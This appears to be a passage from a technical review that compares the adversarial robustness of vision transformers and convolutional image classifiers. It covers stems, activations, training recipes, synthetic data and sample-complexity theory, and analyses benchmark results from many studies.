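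Tang and colleagues' main ranking covers only ordinary training, so it does not contradict Bai and colleagues' result for adversarially trained networks. The adversarially trained pair is more relevant to choosing a network to defend against perturbations of up to 4/255, but it is only one pair.

### Robustness to norms not used in training

Bai and colleagues' two networks were about equally robust to ℓ∞ attacks, but the transformer was much more robust to ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) retested both networks on RobustBench's 5,000 images in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the ResNet-50 with GELU scored 35.54% and the transformer 36.56%. Under ℓ2 attacks with ε = 2, they scored 18.16% and 41.40%. ℓ1 attacks limit the total size of the changes to pixel values, and so favour large changes to a few of them. Under these attacks with ε = 75,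 the ResNet scored 3.90% and the transformer 21.82%.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in a wider comparison on CIFAR-10, *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*. They trained 20 architectures against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, all with AdamW, the same augmentation and 100 epochs. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 columns below show accuracy under PGD with ε = 1.5 and ε = 40, respectively. The networks were not trained against either attack.

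| Network | Main operation | ℓ∞ (AutoAttack) | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet | convolution | 45.81% | 18.60% | 16.46% |
| WideResNet | convolution | 44.13% | 22.55% | 23.68% |
| VGG | convolution | 41.66% | 26.78% | 31.48% |
| Swin | windowed attention | 41.31% | 26.58% | 30.47% |
| CoAtNet | both | 39.85% | 33.80% | 42.30% |
| PVTv2 | attention | 38.18% | 35.77% | 46.14% |
| ViT | attention | 38.00% | 30.86% | 39.27% |
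| CvT | both | 33.67% | 12.75% | 9.25% |

Residual convolutional networks do best under the attack used in training, but several transformers do much better under the other two. Liu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks overfit to the training attack. However, some models don't follow this pattern. Under all three attacks, VGG, an old convolutional design without residual connections, nearly matches Swin, and CvT, a transformer that includes convolutions, is last.

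Model size ranged from under 1 million to 56 million parameters, but it doesn't explain the pattern. ResNeXt and ViT both had between 9 and 10 million parameters, yet ResNeXt led by 4.66 points under ℓ∞ attacks, while ViT led by 17.06 points on the share of images classified correctly under every attack. ViT's lead over ResNet on that measure was smaller on ImageNet (4.69 points) than on CIFAR-10 (14.92 points).

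Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on sparse weights. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels, and therefore how much it can overfit. For linear classifiers whose weights have an ℓp norm of at most Θ, adversarial training raises this complexity by at most

ε · Θ · d^(1−1/p) / √n

where d is the number of input values and n the number of training images. With p = 1 the dependence on d disappears, and limiting the ℓ1 norm tends to make weights sparse. They found that attention layers had more near-zero weights than convolutions did, and extended the argument to a simplified transformer block.

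The experiments only weakly support sparsity as the explanation for the transformers' advantage. When Liu and colleagues used an ℓ1 penalty to push a ResNet towards sparse weights, it gained about two points, but it trailed some transformers by 10 to 20. On ImageNet, 95% of the ViT's weights and 92% of the ResNet's were near zero by their measure, so there is little difference in sparsity to explain the remaining gap.

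Patch size had a much larger effect. Reducing PVTv2's patches from 4 pixels to 1 raised its ℓ∞ accuracy from 38.18% to 46.58%, higher than that of any network in the table, but lowered its ℓ2 accuracy from 35.77% to 23.47% and its ℓ1 accuracy from 46.14% to 24.76%. Its pattern of accuracy across the three norms then resembled a WideResNet's, even though the network still used attention throughout.

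### The patch stem

ResNet-50's stem slides overlapping 7-by-7 filters across the image, while a ViT's patch stem cuts the image into separate squares. ConvNeXt is useful for testing this difference because it is convolutional but has a patch stem.

In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) converted a ResNet-50 into a ConvNeXt-T in steps. They trained each version on ImageNet against single-step ℓ∞ attacks, using the same 16-epoch recipe, and tested it on 1,000 images.

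| Network | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | ℓ2, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| with GELU | 29.6% | 13.6% |
| with patch stem | 27.4% | 35.4% |
| with patch stem and GELU | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| with both and wider, single-channel convolutions | 35.0% | 38.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T without Layer Scale | 36.5% | 36.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.9% | 29.5% |

The patch stem alone, without attention, more than doubled ℓ2 accuracy. It made little difference to ℓ∞ accuracy on its own, but GELU added 6.0 points to the ResNet with the patch stem and only 1.5 without it. The 1.5-point gain is also well below the nine points that Bai and colleagues found, so the benefit of a smooth activation depends heavily on the rest of the setup.

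In the final row, Layer Scale, which multiplies each channel of a block's output by a learned factor, raised ℓ∞ accuracy by 1.4 points but lowered ℓ2 accuracy by 7.2 points. The ℓ∞ gain is about the standard error of a score on 1,000 images.

In a longer, 100-epoch run, the modified ResNet-50 with a patch stem, GELU and single-channel convolutions reached 44.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 36.7% for the ResNet-50 with GELU alone and 46.2% for ConvNeXt-T. Part of its gain may come from a stronger training attack, because it trained against up to three attack steps and the other two networks against at most two. Under ℓ2 attacks it scored 34.3%, closing about 15 of the 21 points between the GELU ResNet (19.2%) and DeiT-S (40.1%). It closed less of the gap under ℓ1 attacks, where it scored 11.2%, the GELU ResNet 3.9% and DeiT-S 21.7%.

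Croce and Hein conjecture that the patch stem works as a kind of dimensionality reduction. For a vector with d values,

‖x‖∞ ≤ ‖x‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖x‖∞

so the two norms can differ by a factor of up to √d. For a whole ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388. For a single 4-by-4 patch with three colours it is about 7. If the network handles each patch separately at first, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks may look more alike to it, and training against one would help more against the other.

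### The convolutional stem

Singh and colleagues replaced the patch stem with a convolutional one. For a ViT with 16-by-16 patches, the new stem has four convolutions, each of which halves the resolution and is followed by normalisation and GELU. For ConvNeXt-T, it has two 3-by-3 convolutions. The change increases compute by 8.1% for ViT-S and 2.9% for ConvNeXt-T.

They also tested Isotropic ConvNeXt, which is laid out like a ViT, with 16-by-16 patches and one resolution throughout, but replaces attention with single-channel convolutions. Each pair of numbers below gives accuracy with the patch stem and then with the convolutional stem, after 300 epochs of ℓ∞ training on ImageNet.

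| Network | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.6% / 49.5% | 38.0% / 48.4% | 14.9% / 24.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 44.2% / 45.9% | 36.6% / 49.2% | 14.9% / 27.9% |
| ViT-S | 44.0% / 48.1% | 37.5% / 50.4% | 15.1% / 26.7% |

All three networks gained at least ten points under ℓ2 attacks. Only the ViT gained much under ℓ∞ attacks, which reduced ConvNeXt-T's lead over it from 4.6 points to 1.4.

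The ℓ∞ gain probably comes partly from easier optimisation. Earlier work found that a convolutional stem makes ordinary ViT training more stable and less sensitive to the choice of optimiser, and adversarial training is harder than ordinary training. Some of the gain also depends on the stem's capacity. In a shorter experiment with ViT-S, the full stem scored 43.3%, a version with fewer channels scored 41.1%, and the patch stem scored 39.2%.

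The gains under ℓ2 and ℓ1 are harder to explain. Croce and Hein's conjecture depends on non-overlapping patches, but a convolutional stem transfers better even though its windows overlap. Filter size seemed to matter in ConvNeXt-T, where shrinking the first filter of a two-layer stem from 7 to 5 to 3 pixels raised ℓ2 accuracy from 38.8% to 44.2% to 47.8%. But the 5-pixel and 3-pixel versions performed almost equally after ordinary pre-training of the whole network. In ViT-S, stems with 7-pixel first filters did as well under ℓ2 attacks as the one with 3-pixel filters, and better under ℓ1. Singh and colleagues leave the cause open.

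### Robust accuracy by size

With convolutional stems, ConvNeXt stayed ahead of ViT under ℓ∞ attacks at all three sizes that Singh and colleagues trained.

| Network | Parameters | Epochs | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 28.6M | 300 | 49.46% | 48.42% |
| ViT-S | 22.8M | 300 | 48.08% | 50.40% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50.3M | 50 | 52.42% | 50.88% |
| ViT-M | 39.5M | 50 | 48.80% | 50.56% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.8M | 250 | 56.14% | 49.12% |
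| ViT-B | 87.1M | 250 | 54.66% | 56.30% |

Training with three attack steps instead of two raised ConvNeXt-T to 50.16% and ConvNeXt-B to 56.28%. ConvNeXt-T, the smaller of the two, beats a 104-million-parameter residual network from *RobArch*, which scored 48.92%.

From the smallest size to the largest, both families gained about 6.6 points under ℓ∞ attacks. Under ℓ2 attacks, ViT gained 5.9 points and ConvNeXt only 0.7. Increasing ConvNeXt's size therefore mainly improved its robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, the kind used in training, while increasing ViT's size improved its robustness to both.

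Swin does about as well as ConvNeXt. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), which introduced ARES-Bench, trained ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B for 300 epochs each against three attack steps. In Singh and colleagues' tests, ConvNeXt-B scored 55.82% and Swin-B scored 56.16%. The difference is 17 images out of 5,000, which is smaller than AutoAttack's possible error on a Swin.

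The large versions also have similar scores. In 2026, Reznik and colleagues confirmed the ARES scores on a sample of 1,000 images, where ConvNeXt-L reached 60.1%, 2.2 points behind Swin-L, compared with a gap of about one point on the leaderboard. The two networks are nearly the same size and were trained with the same type of recipe, so this is one of the better-matched comparisons of large models. But it is weak evidence about plain ViTs, because Swin and ConvNeXt share much of their layout.

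The ARES ViT-B scored 49.7% on the same 1,000 images. Singh and colleagues reached 50.02% with a patch-stem ViT-B after 50 epochs, and they list another group's ViT-B at 53.50% after 300 epochs. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 43.04% for its ViT-B. Published scores for ViT-B span about ten points, similar to the spread among Swin-B networks.

Mao and colleagues' toolkit also shows that unequal recipes persisted after 2021. By default, it trains convolutional networks for 90 epochs using SGD with random crops and flips, and ViTs for 300 epochs using AdamW with five stronger augmentations. Its Swin-B scored 47.42% and its ResNet-101 41.04%, but the Swin-B also has about twice as many parameters. The transformers' training length is unclear, since Singh and colleagues list it as 90 epochs.

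### Attention, convolution and the limits of matching

The most direct test of attention compares ViT-S with Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which have the same layout and about 22 million parameters each. With patch stems, their accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks was almost equal, at 44.0% and 44.2%. With convolutional stems, the ViT led by 2.2 points. CoAtNet allows a similar test on CIFAR-10 because each of its last three stages can use either attention or convolution. Liu and colleagues found 37.27% ℓ∞ accuracy with attention in all three stages and 35.59% with convolution in all three. Under ℓ2 attacks, the scores were 31.95% and 29.03%. Adding attention did not always help, since a version with attention in one stage did worse than the version with none.

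Attention therefore seems to add zero to three points when the rest of the design stays fixed. The stem, activation function and patch size can each have a larger effect, and designers can change all three in either a convolutional network or a transformer.

Training every network with the same recipe does not guarantee a fair ranking either. Singh and colleagues improved their training in stages and applied each stage to every network. These are the ℓ∞ scores with convolutional stems.

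| Training | ConvNeXt-T | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 epochs from random weights, light augmentation | 37.6% | 33.5% | 34.4% |
| + start from an ordinarily trained network | 42.2% | 41.8% | 44.3% |
| + heavy augmentation | 47.5% | 42.1% | 44.0% |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 49.5% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

Both models used the same recipe within each row, but ConvNeXt-T led ViT-S by 3.2 points in the first row and trailed it by 2.1 in the second. Heavy augmentation then added 5.3 points to ConvNeXt-T, which led by 3.5 points in the third row, but added nothing to ViT-S, which needed longer training to benefit. Whether a study favoured the transformer or the convolutional network would therefore have depended on the recipe at which it stopped.

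Matching by size is approximate too, since ConvNeXt-T has a quarter more parameters than ViT-S with a convolutional stem but uses 8% less compute. The starting points also differed slightly, because Singh and colleagues could begin with public weights for the patch-stem networks but had to give the convolutional-stem versions another 50 to 100 epochs of ordinary training. The extra training probably did not inflate the stem's benefit much, because the convolutional-stem versions began adversarial training with slightly lower clean accuracy.

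## Do vision transformers need more data to become robust?

Plain vision transformers did poorly on CIFAR-10's robustness benchmark until 2025, when ViTs trained on 50 million synthetic images passed the best WideResNets. Transformers may need more data than convolutional networks to become robust, but the same synthetic images also greatly improve WideResNets, and several earlier transformers failed because of how researchers trained them. Nobody has fully carried out the comparison needed to separate the effects of architecture, data and training.

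### Three explanations and how to test them

- **Transformers need more data.** They have weak built-in assumptions about images, so they must learn from examples what a convolutional network has from the start.
- **Robustness needs more data.** Any network needs more examples to resist attacks than to classify clean images, and transformers are no exception.
- **The training recipe is wrong.** Researchers tuned adversarial training on convolutional networks, or borrowed settings from ordinary transformer training, and neither recipe suits a transformer under attack.

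A two-by-two experiment can help to tell them apart. Train a ViT and a WideResNet, each with the original images alone and with many extra images. Let V₀ and V₁ be the ViT's robust accuracy without and with the extra images, and W₀ and W₁ the WideResNet's. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two gains:

D = (V₁ − V₀) − (W₁ − W₀)

If transformers need more data than other networks to become robust, D is well above zero. If all networks need more data, both gains are large and D is close to zero. If the training recipe is the problem, a change to the ViT's training raises V₀ without any added images. More than one of these explanations can hold at once. A large D can also result from a bad recipe, because a ViT that trains badly on the original images and well on the larger set will produce one whatever its architecture requires.

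Accuracy on the training images also helps distinguish a shortage of data from a bad training recipe. A network trained on too little data fits its training images, even under attack, but fails on new ones, whereas a network with a bad recipe often fails on both.

### Why any network may need more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. They used a problem simple enough to analyse exactly, with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An example x is a list of d numbers, equal to y·θ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates are about 1 in size. σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4), so when d is large, the noise in each coordinate can be much larger than the signal.

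A single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The classifier sets w = y·x using that example and classifies new inputs by the sign of the inner product ⟨w, x⟩. Each coordinate is unreliable on its own, but the errors are independent, so they mostly cancel when the inner product sums over d coordinates.

An attacker prevents this cancellation. Suppose the classifier averages n examples, so that w equals θ plus noise of about σ/√n per coordinate. The true signal contributes about d to the score. An attacker who can move every coordinate by ε pushes each one against the sign of w, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w. While noise dominates w, that is roughly ε·d·σ/√n. The signal wins only if n is larger than about ε²σ², and with σ = d^(1/4) this becomes

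n ≈ ε²√d

Schmidt and colleagues prove that a number of examples on this order is enough. They also prove that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer. This lower bound applies to all architectures, whether they use convolution or attention.

The other example from Schmidt and colleagues limits this conclusion. In it, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each input to +1 or −1 removes small perturbations and needs no more examples than ordinary learning does. They saw a similar effect on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, where adding a rounding step to the network greatly reduced the data it needed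 to be robust. Architecture can therefore change how much data robustness requires, but only if it suits the structure of the data.

Photographs follow neither model. Later proofs described in the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also assume Gaussian data, so the theory makes it plausible that robustness generally needs more data, but doesn't establish how much CIFAR-10 requires. Experiments give more direct evidence. Under attack, Schmidt and colleagues' WideResNet classified almost all CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 47% of test images, a gap of about 50 points. Its clean accuracy was about 87%, so most of the failure to generalise was in robustness. This convolutional network clearly had too little training data to be robust on new images.

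### Recipes that failed on transformers

The early failures of transformers on CIFAR-10 looked like underfitting. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained a ViT-B with 4-by-4 patches from random weights, and the network's robust accuracy on the *training* images reached only about 30%. More images would not obviously have helped, because the network could not fit the 50,000 it had.

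Ordinary pre-training on ImageNet classification solved much of the problem, raising robust accuracy by about 16 points on average. Because it also trained the network on real photographs outside CIFAR-10, the gain could come from better starting weights or from more data. Mo and colleagues compared pre-training sets of 1.2 million and 14 million images, and the larger set gave slightly lower robust accuracy. If the gain came mainly from more data, more than ten times as many images should have helped, so the starting weights are the likelier cause.

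Gradient clipping had an even larger effect. It scales down any gradient longer than a set limit, here 1. Without it, the gradients of the pre-trained ViT-B exploded at the start of adversarial training, and both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 10%, no better than guessing. With clipping, the same network trained on the same images reached 85.53% clean and 48.33% robust accuracy. The robust accuracy of DeiT-S, a smaller ViT, rose from 10% to 47.26%. Clipping made little difference to Swin-B (44.90% to 45.28%) and almost none to convolutional networks. A standard convolutional training recipe without clipping would therefore have made ViTs seem unable to become robust on CIFAR-10.

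Other results from the same experiments do suggest a shortage of data. Once the pre-trained ViT-B could fit the training images, doubling its training from 40 to 80 epochs did not help and may have lowered its robustness. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, and Mixup, which blends two images, improved its robustness. A network with too few examples would show this pattern, but RandAugment, which applies a series of random distortions, lowered robustness.

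With the improved recipe, Mo and colleagues compared Swin transformers with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes.

| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.5M | 49.02% | 61.00% |
| Swin-Ti | 27.5M | 43.98% | 71.80% |
| WRN-50-2 | 66.9M | 51.33% | 62.00% |
| Swin-S | 48.8M | 44.88% | 73.80% |

The transformers trail by five to six points on CIFAR-10 but lead by more than ten on Imagenette. The number of adversarial training images can't explain this reversal, because Imagenette is the smaller dataset, with ten ImageNet classes of about 1,300 photographs each. Image resolution and pre-training are more plausible explanations. The transformers started from weights trained on ImageNet, which includes Imagenette's classes.

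On full ImageNet, changing only the training recipe moved a transformer from behind a ResNet-50 to ahead of it in robust accuracy. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) first trained XCiT-S with the usual settings for ordinary transformer training, which combine four strong augmentations with a small weight decay. It reached 28.70% robust accuracy, compared with 35.51% for a ResNet-50 with GELU. They then kept only basic augmentations such as flips, crops and colour changes, increased the weight decay, and raised ε gradually at the start of training. Using the same ImageNet images, XCiT-S gained 13.1 points, which put it about six points ahead of the ResNet-50.

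In a search over 16 combinations on 100 ImageNet classes, the lightest augmentation beat the full set by 3.84 points under APGD-CE, and the networks with the best robust accuracy also had the best clean accuracy. This is evidence that a lack of examples is not the main obstacle to robustness. Strong augmentation is the usual substitute for missing data, and in ordinary training it compensates for the transformer's weak assumptions about images. If missing data were also the main problem under attack, reducing augmentation should have hurt. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that adversarial perturbations already make training hard enough. They also found that attacks with few steps, the kind used during training, were more effective against the network with the light recipe, so it learned from stronger adversarial examples.

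XCiT contains small convolutions as well as attention, so its results do not test attention alone. In the same experiments, it did better than DeiT, a plain ViT design. Debenedetti and colleagues credit this to XCiT's attention between channels, but the convolutions may also have contributed. The light recipe improved DeiT too, so its benefit does not depend on the convolutions.

Augmentation may still help if training lasts long enough. In the matched ImageNet comparisons, heavy augmentation had not improved a ViT-S after 50 epochs, but the network kept improving over 300 epochs.

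### ViTs with 50 million synthetic images

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) trained plain ViTs from random weights on CIFAR images and the synthetic images that Wang and colleagues had made for WideResNets. It kept most of the WideResNet recipe, including TRADES with ten attack steps, weight averaging and a mix of 80% synthetic and 20% original images. The main change was to replace stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Lion, an optimiser that updates each weight by the sign of a running average of its gradients.

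The table compares their results under AutoAttack with Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16. Every network had 50 million synthetic images available.

| Network | Parameters | Epochs | CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 ℓ2 | CIFAR-100 ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267M | 2,000 | 70.69% | 84.86% | 42.67% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85M | 2,000 | 71.31% | 85.40% | 42.74% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85M | 6,000 | 72.52% | 85.86% | – |
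| ViT-L/2 | 302M | 2,000 | 72.17% | 85.67% | – |
| ViT-L/2 | 302M | 6,000 | – | 86.06% | 44.07% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302M | 10,000 | 74.97% | – | – |

At 2,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 beats WRN-70-16 on all three benchmarks with a third of the parameters and a little over half the operations per image (21.85 billion against 38.81 billion). The margins are small, at 0.62 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on CIFAR-100, and AutoAttack's possible bias between the two families is larger than either. Tuning also accounts for part of the CIFAR-10 lead. Wu and colleagues chose β = 3 by comparing test accuracy across five values. With β = 5 and the label smoothing that Wang and colleagues used for WideResNets, ViT-B/2 scored 71.07%, which cuts the lead to 0.38 points. The safest conclusion is that a plain ViT can match a much larger WideResNet when both are trained on these images.

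ViT-L/2's 74.97% is 4.28 points above WRN-70-16, but it trained for five times as many epochs. Two thirds of that lead, 2.80 points, appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 epochs. Judging by the training speeds Wu and colleagues report, the long ViT-L/2 run took about 16 times as much computing time as the 2,000-epoch run of ViT-B/2. The closest available comparison for ViT-L/2 is the leaderboard's WRN-94-16, which also trained for 10,000 epochs, with more and better synthetic images. It scores 73.71%, 1.26 points below ViT-L/2.

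Wu and colleagues tested whether the optimiser explained the ViTs' success by comparing SGD and Lion on both architectures. The choice made little difference to the WideResNet, but the ViT needed Lion to perform well. WRN-28-10 scored 67.31% with SGD and 67.42% with Lion, a difference within the usual variation between runs, although Lion was unstable on this network until they halved the learning rate and doubled the weight decay. ViT-B/2 reached only 75.06% clean accuracy with SGD, and they report no robust accuracy for that run.

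Mo and colleagues had found the opposite for ViTs. Their ViT-B scored 49.06% with SGD and 46.76% with AdamW, another adaptive optimiser, under the same learning-rate schedule. But they started from pre-trained weights and clipped the gradients, whereas Wu and colleagues started from random weights, used a learning rate tuned for WideResNets, and don't list clipping among their settings. SGD probably failed because of that combination rather than because of ViTs in general.

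### Comparing the gains from data

Wu and colleagues also varied the share of synthetic images in ViT-B/2's training data from none to all. To save compute, they trained for 1,000 epochs and tested with PGD-40, a 40-step attack weaker than AutoAttack (AA). Their table labels these results "AA", but the caption and text identify the attack as PGD-40.

| Synthetic share | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-40 |
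|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 40% | 93.00% | 70.01% |
| 60% | 93.62% | 72.27% |
| 80% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The gain of almost 17 points shows that ViT-B/2 benefits greatly from more data. Wu and colleagues' claim that ViTs need more data than WideResNets is weakly supported. They base it on the best share being 90% for the ViT and 80% for WideResNets, but the ViT's scores at those two shares differ by only 0.25 points.

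A fairer test is to measure how much a WideResNet gains from the same kind of images. Wang and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with different numbers of synthetic images and also tested it with PGD-40. They report the best accuracy during training and the final accuracy.

| Synthetic images | Best | Last |
|---|---|---|
| none | 55.66% | 46.47% |
| 50,000 | 56.96% | 50.02% |
| 100,000 | 59.85% | 54.95% |
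| 200,000 | 61.69% | 60.32% |
| 500,000 | 63.85% | 63.69% |
| 1 million | 64.67% | 64.50% |
| 50 million | 65.35% | 65.23% |

Without synthetic images, this WideResNet's robust accuracy drops nine points by the end of training because of robust overfitting. With 500,000 synthetic images, the drop almost disappears, and increasing the number to 50 million adds only 1.5 points to the best accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute this plateau to the network's limited capacity. Longer training also helps the network use the data. With 20 million images, raising the number of epochs from 400 to 2,400 increased robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.84% to 67.30%.

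The two tables measure different things because Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images, while Wang and colleagues varied their number. But Wang and colleagues also trained WRN-28-10 for 800 epochs in two settings that nearly match rows of the ViT's table, one with no synthetic images and one with an 80% share drawn from 20 million synthetic images. The ViT results come from the end of training, while the WideResNet has results from both the end and the checkpoint that early stopping selected.

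| Network and checkpoint | No synthetic images | 80% synthetic | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2, last | 56.85% | 73.52% | 16.67 |
| WRN-28-10, last | 45.75% | 66.72% | 20.97 |
| WRN-28-10, early stopping | 53.86% | 66.61% | 12.75 |

At the end of training, the WideResNet gains more from synthetic data than the ViT, so D is −4.3 points. Early stopping would mainly raise the scores of networks trained without synthetic images. It cuts the WideResNet's gain to 12.75 points, and the ViT's gain would be at most about 16.67. With early stopping for both networks, D is therefore at most about 3.9 points and could be zero or negative. These results do not establish that ViTs gain more robustness from data than WideResNets.

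A ViT can achieve useful robustness on CIFAR-10 without extra images. ViT-B/2 trained on only the original 50,000 images beats WRN-28-10 under PGD-40, even when WRN-28-10 is trained with early stopping. Part of this lead is due to size, because ViT-B/2 has more than twice as many parameters. PGD-40 may also overestimate the ViT's robustness. With an 80% share, ViT-B/2's PGD-40 score after 1,000 epochs is 2.2 points above its AutoAttack score after 2,000, while WRN-28-10's two scores usually differ by little more than one point.

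The strongest sign that vision transformers need more data than WideResNets is in clean accuracy. ViT-B/2 gains 17.0 points of clean accuracy from an 80% share of synthetic images, whereas WRN-28-10 gains 10.0 at the end of training and 8.5 with early stopping. Without synthetic images, the ViT's clean accuracy is 77.16%, about five points below the WideResNet's. The ViT was trained with a lower β, which normally favours clean accuracy, so β doesn't explain the deficit, but strong weight decay might. Wu and colleagues attribute the ViT's weakness to overfitting, but the results don't include its accuracy on training images, which would show whether it overfitted or underfitted.

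### Whether synthetic images count as extra data

For a classifier, 50 million synthetic images are extra training examples. If an epoch contains 50,000 images, as in Wang and colleagues' setup, a ViT trained for 1,000 epochs on the originals alone sees each one 1,000 times. With a 90% synthetic share, it sees each original 100 times and draws 45 million synthetic images, most of which it has not seen before. It therefore has much less chance to memorise individual examples.

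The synthetic images add little new information about the world, since their generator learned only from the 50,000 original CIFAR-10 images. The strongest evidence is in the last row of Wu and colleagues' table of shares, where ViT-B/2 trained only on synthetic images scored within 0.21 points of the best mix. Everything it learned about the ten classes came through a generator trained on the standard dataset. The 50,000 originals therefore held enough information to train a robust ViT, but the ViT had difficulty learning it from them directly.

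A generator's architecture also biases it towards certain image patterns. The diffusion model that Wang and colleagues used is built largely from convolutions, which favour local patterns. A transformer trained on its images may therefore learn some of the biases that are built into a WideResNet. If so, the transformer's apparent need for more data is partly a need for those biases. Training the same ViT on images from a generator without convolutions would test this.

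On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes taken from ImageNet, the benefit of synthetic images depends heavily on which real images the generator was trained on. Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10, trained without synthetic images, scored 21.56%. Wang and colleagues reached 23.40% with 1 million images from a generator trained on TinyImageNet alone, but 31.30% when the generator was trained on all of ImageNet. Synthetic images from a generator trained only on the benchmark's own training set are therefore a different resource from those of a generator trained on more photographs.

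The quality of synthetic images affects robustness, as well as their quantity. Wang and colleagues varied the number of steps the generator took per image and used the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to measure how far the images were from real ones, where lower is better. With 1 million images made in five steps, the FID was 35.54 and WRN-28-10 reached 57.78% robust accuracy. With 20 steps, the FID was 1.82 and robust accuracy was 63.35%. Even the lower-quality images helped, since training without synthetic images gave 54.37%.

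The choice of images can also favour one architecture. For their smaller set, Wang and colleagues generated 5 million images and kept the 20% in each class that a WRN-28-10 classified most confidently. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* instead drew its 1 million images at random from the same 5 million, to avoid bias from that classifier. The ViTs' set of 50 million images was not filtered this way, so it was not biased towards images that a WideResNet classifies confidently.

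### ViTs on small datasets in 2026

*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported that, without synthetic data, ViT-B/16 still had lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than convolutional networks under every training method tested. With one method, DenseNet-121 scored 61.03% and ViT-B/16 scored 52.39%, and with another the scores were 62.68% and 48.53%.

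The setup makes this weak evidence about transformers in general. Wei and colleagues trained every network for 100 epochs with batches of 32, a single learning rate and ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. They then tested with ℓ2 AutoAttack at ε = 0.5, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard's ℓ∞ results. A patch size of 16 also suits CIFAR-10 poorly unless the images are enlarged first, because it divides a 32-by-32 image into four patches, compared with 256 for ViT-B/2. Wei and colleagues mention neither enlargement nor pre-training.

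Wei and colleagues attribute the weak results to severe underfitting and unstable gradients. As evidence, they measured how much the average size of the input gradient varied between batches, relative to its mean, and found 0.345 for ViT-B/16, 0.268 for DenseNet-121 and 0.247 for ResNet-18. They describe ViTs as needing a lot of data, but underfitting and noisy gradients are closer to the training problems that pre-training and gradient clipping had reduced in 2022. The ViT's low-data result was obtained with a training recipe that probably does not suit the model.

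Pre-trained ViTs did somewhat better with a different training objective. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty that reduces correlations between a network's weights. Without new images, the penalty raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.33% to 48.97% for ViT-B and from 47.26% to 48.36% for DeiT-S. On Imagenette the gains were 2.2 and 3.4 points. The baselines on both datasets match Mo and colleagues' figures to the last digit and use the same recipe, so they do not count as an independent replication of the 2022 results.

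Settings can carry over between architectures when the method adapts to the network. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) presents a fast adversarial training method that adjusts the attack step size to the curvature of the loss. With one fixed set of hyperparameters, it matched or beat other fast methods on several residual networks and a ViT. The paper compares each score with the best fast method on the same network, so the result is evidence about the training method and doesn't rank the architectures.

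### A theory of how much data a robust ViT needs

Benign overfitting occurs when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, including the noise, and still does well on new examples. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) works out when this can happen in a simplified ViT with one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer.

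In their model, an image has M patches. One contains a signal vector μ that depends on the class, and the rest contain Gaussian noise. An attacker can change each patch by a Euclidean distance of up to τ. The result depends on the number of training images N and the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d), where d is the number of values in a patch and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

When τ is small compared with ‖μ‖, attention learns to pick out the signal patch, and N · SNR² only needs to exceed a constant. Halving the signal-to-noise ratio then quadruples the number of images required. Under a stronger attack, the perturbations cancel what attention would have learned. All patches keep nearly equal weight, and the ViT turns into a linear model that needs M times as many training steps and a larger N · SNR². In both cases the robust test error is at most

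exp(−C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

for some constant C. Once τ reaches ‖μ‖, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%, however much data it has.

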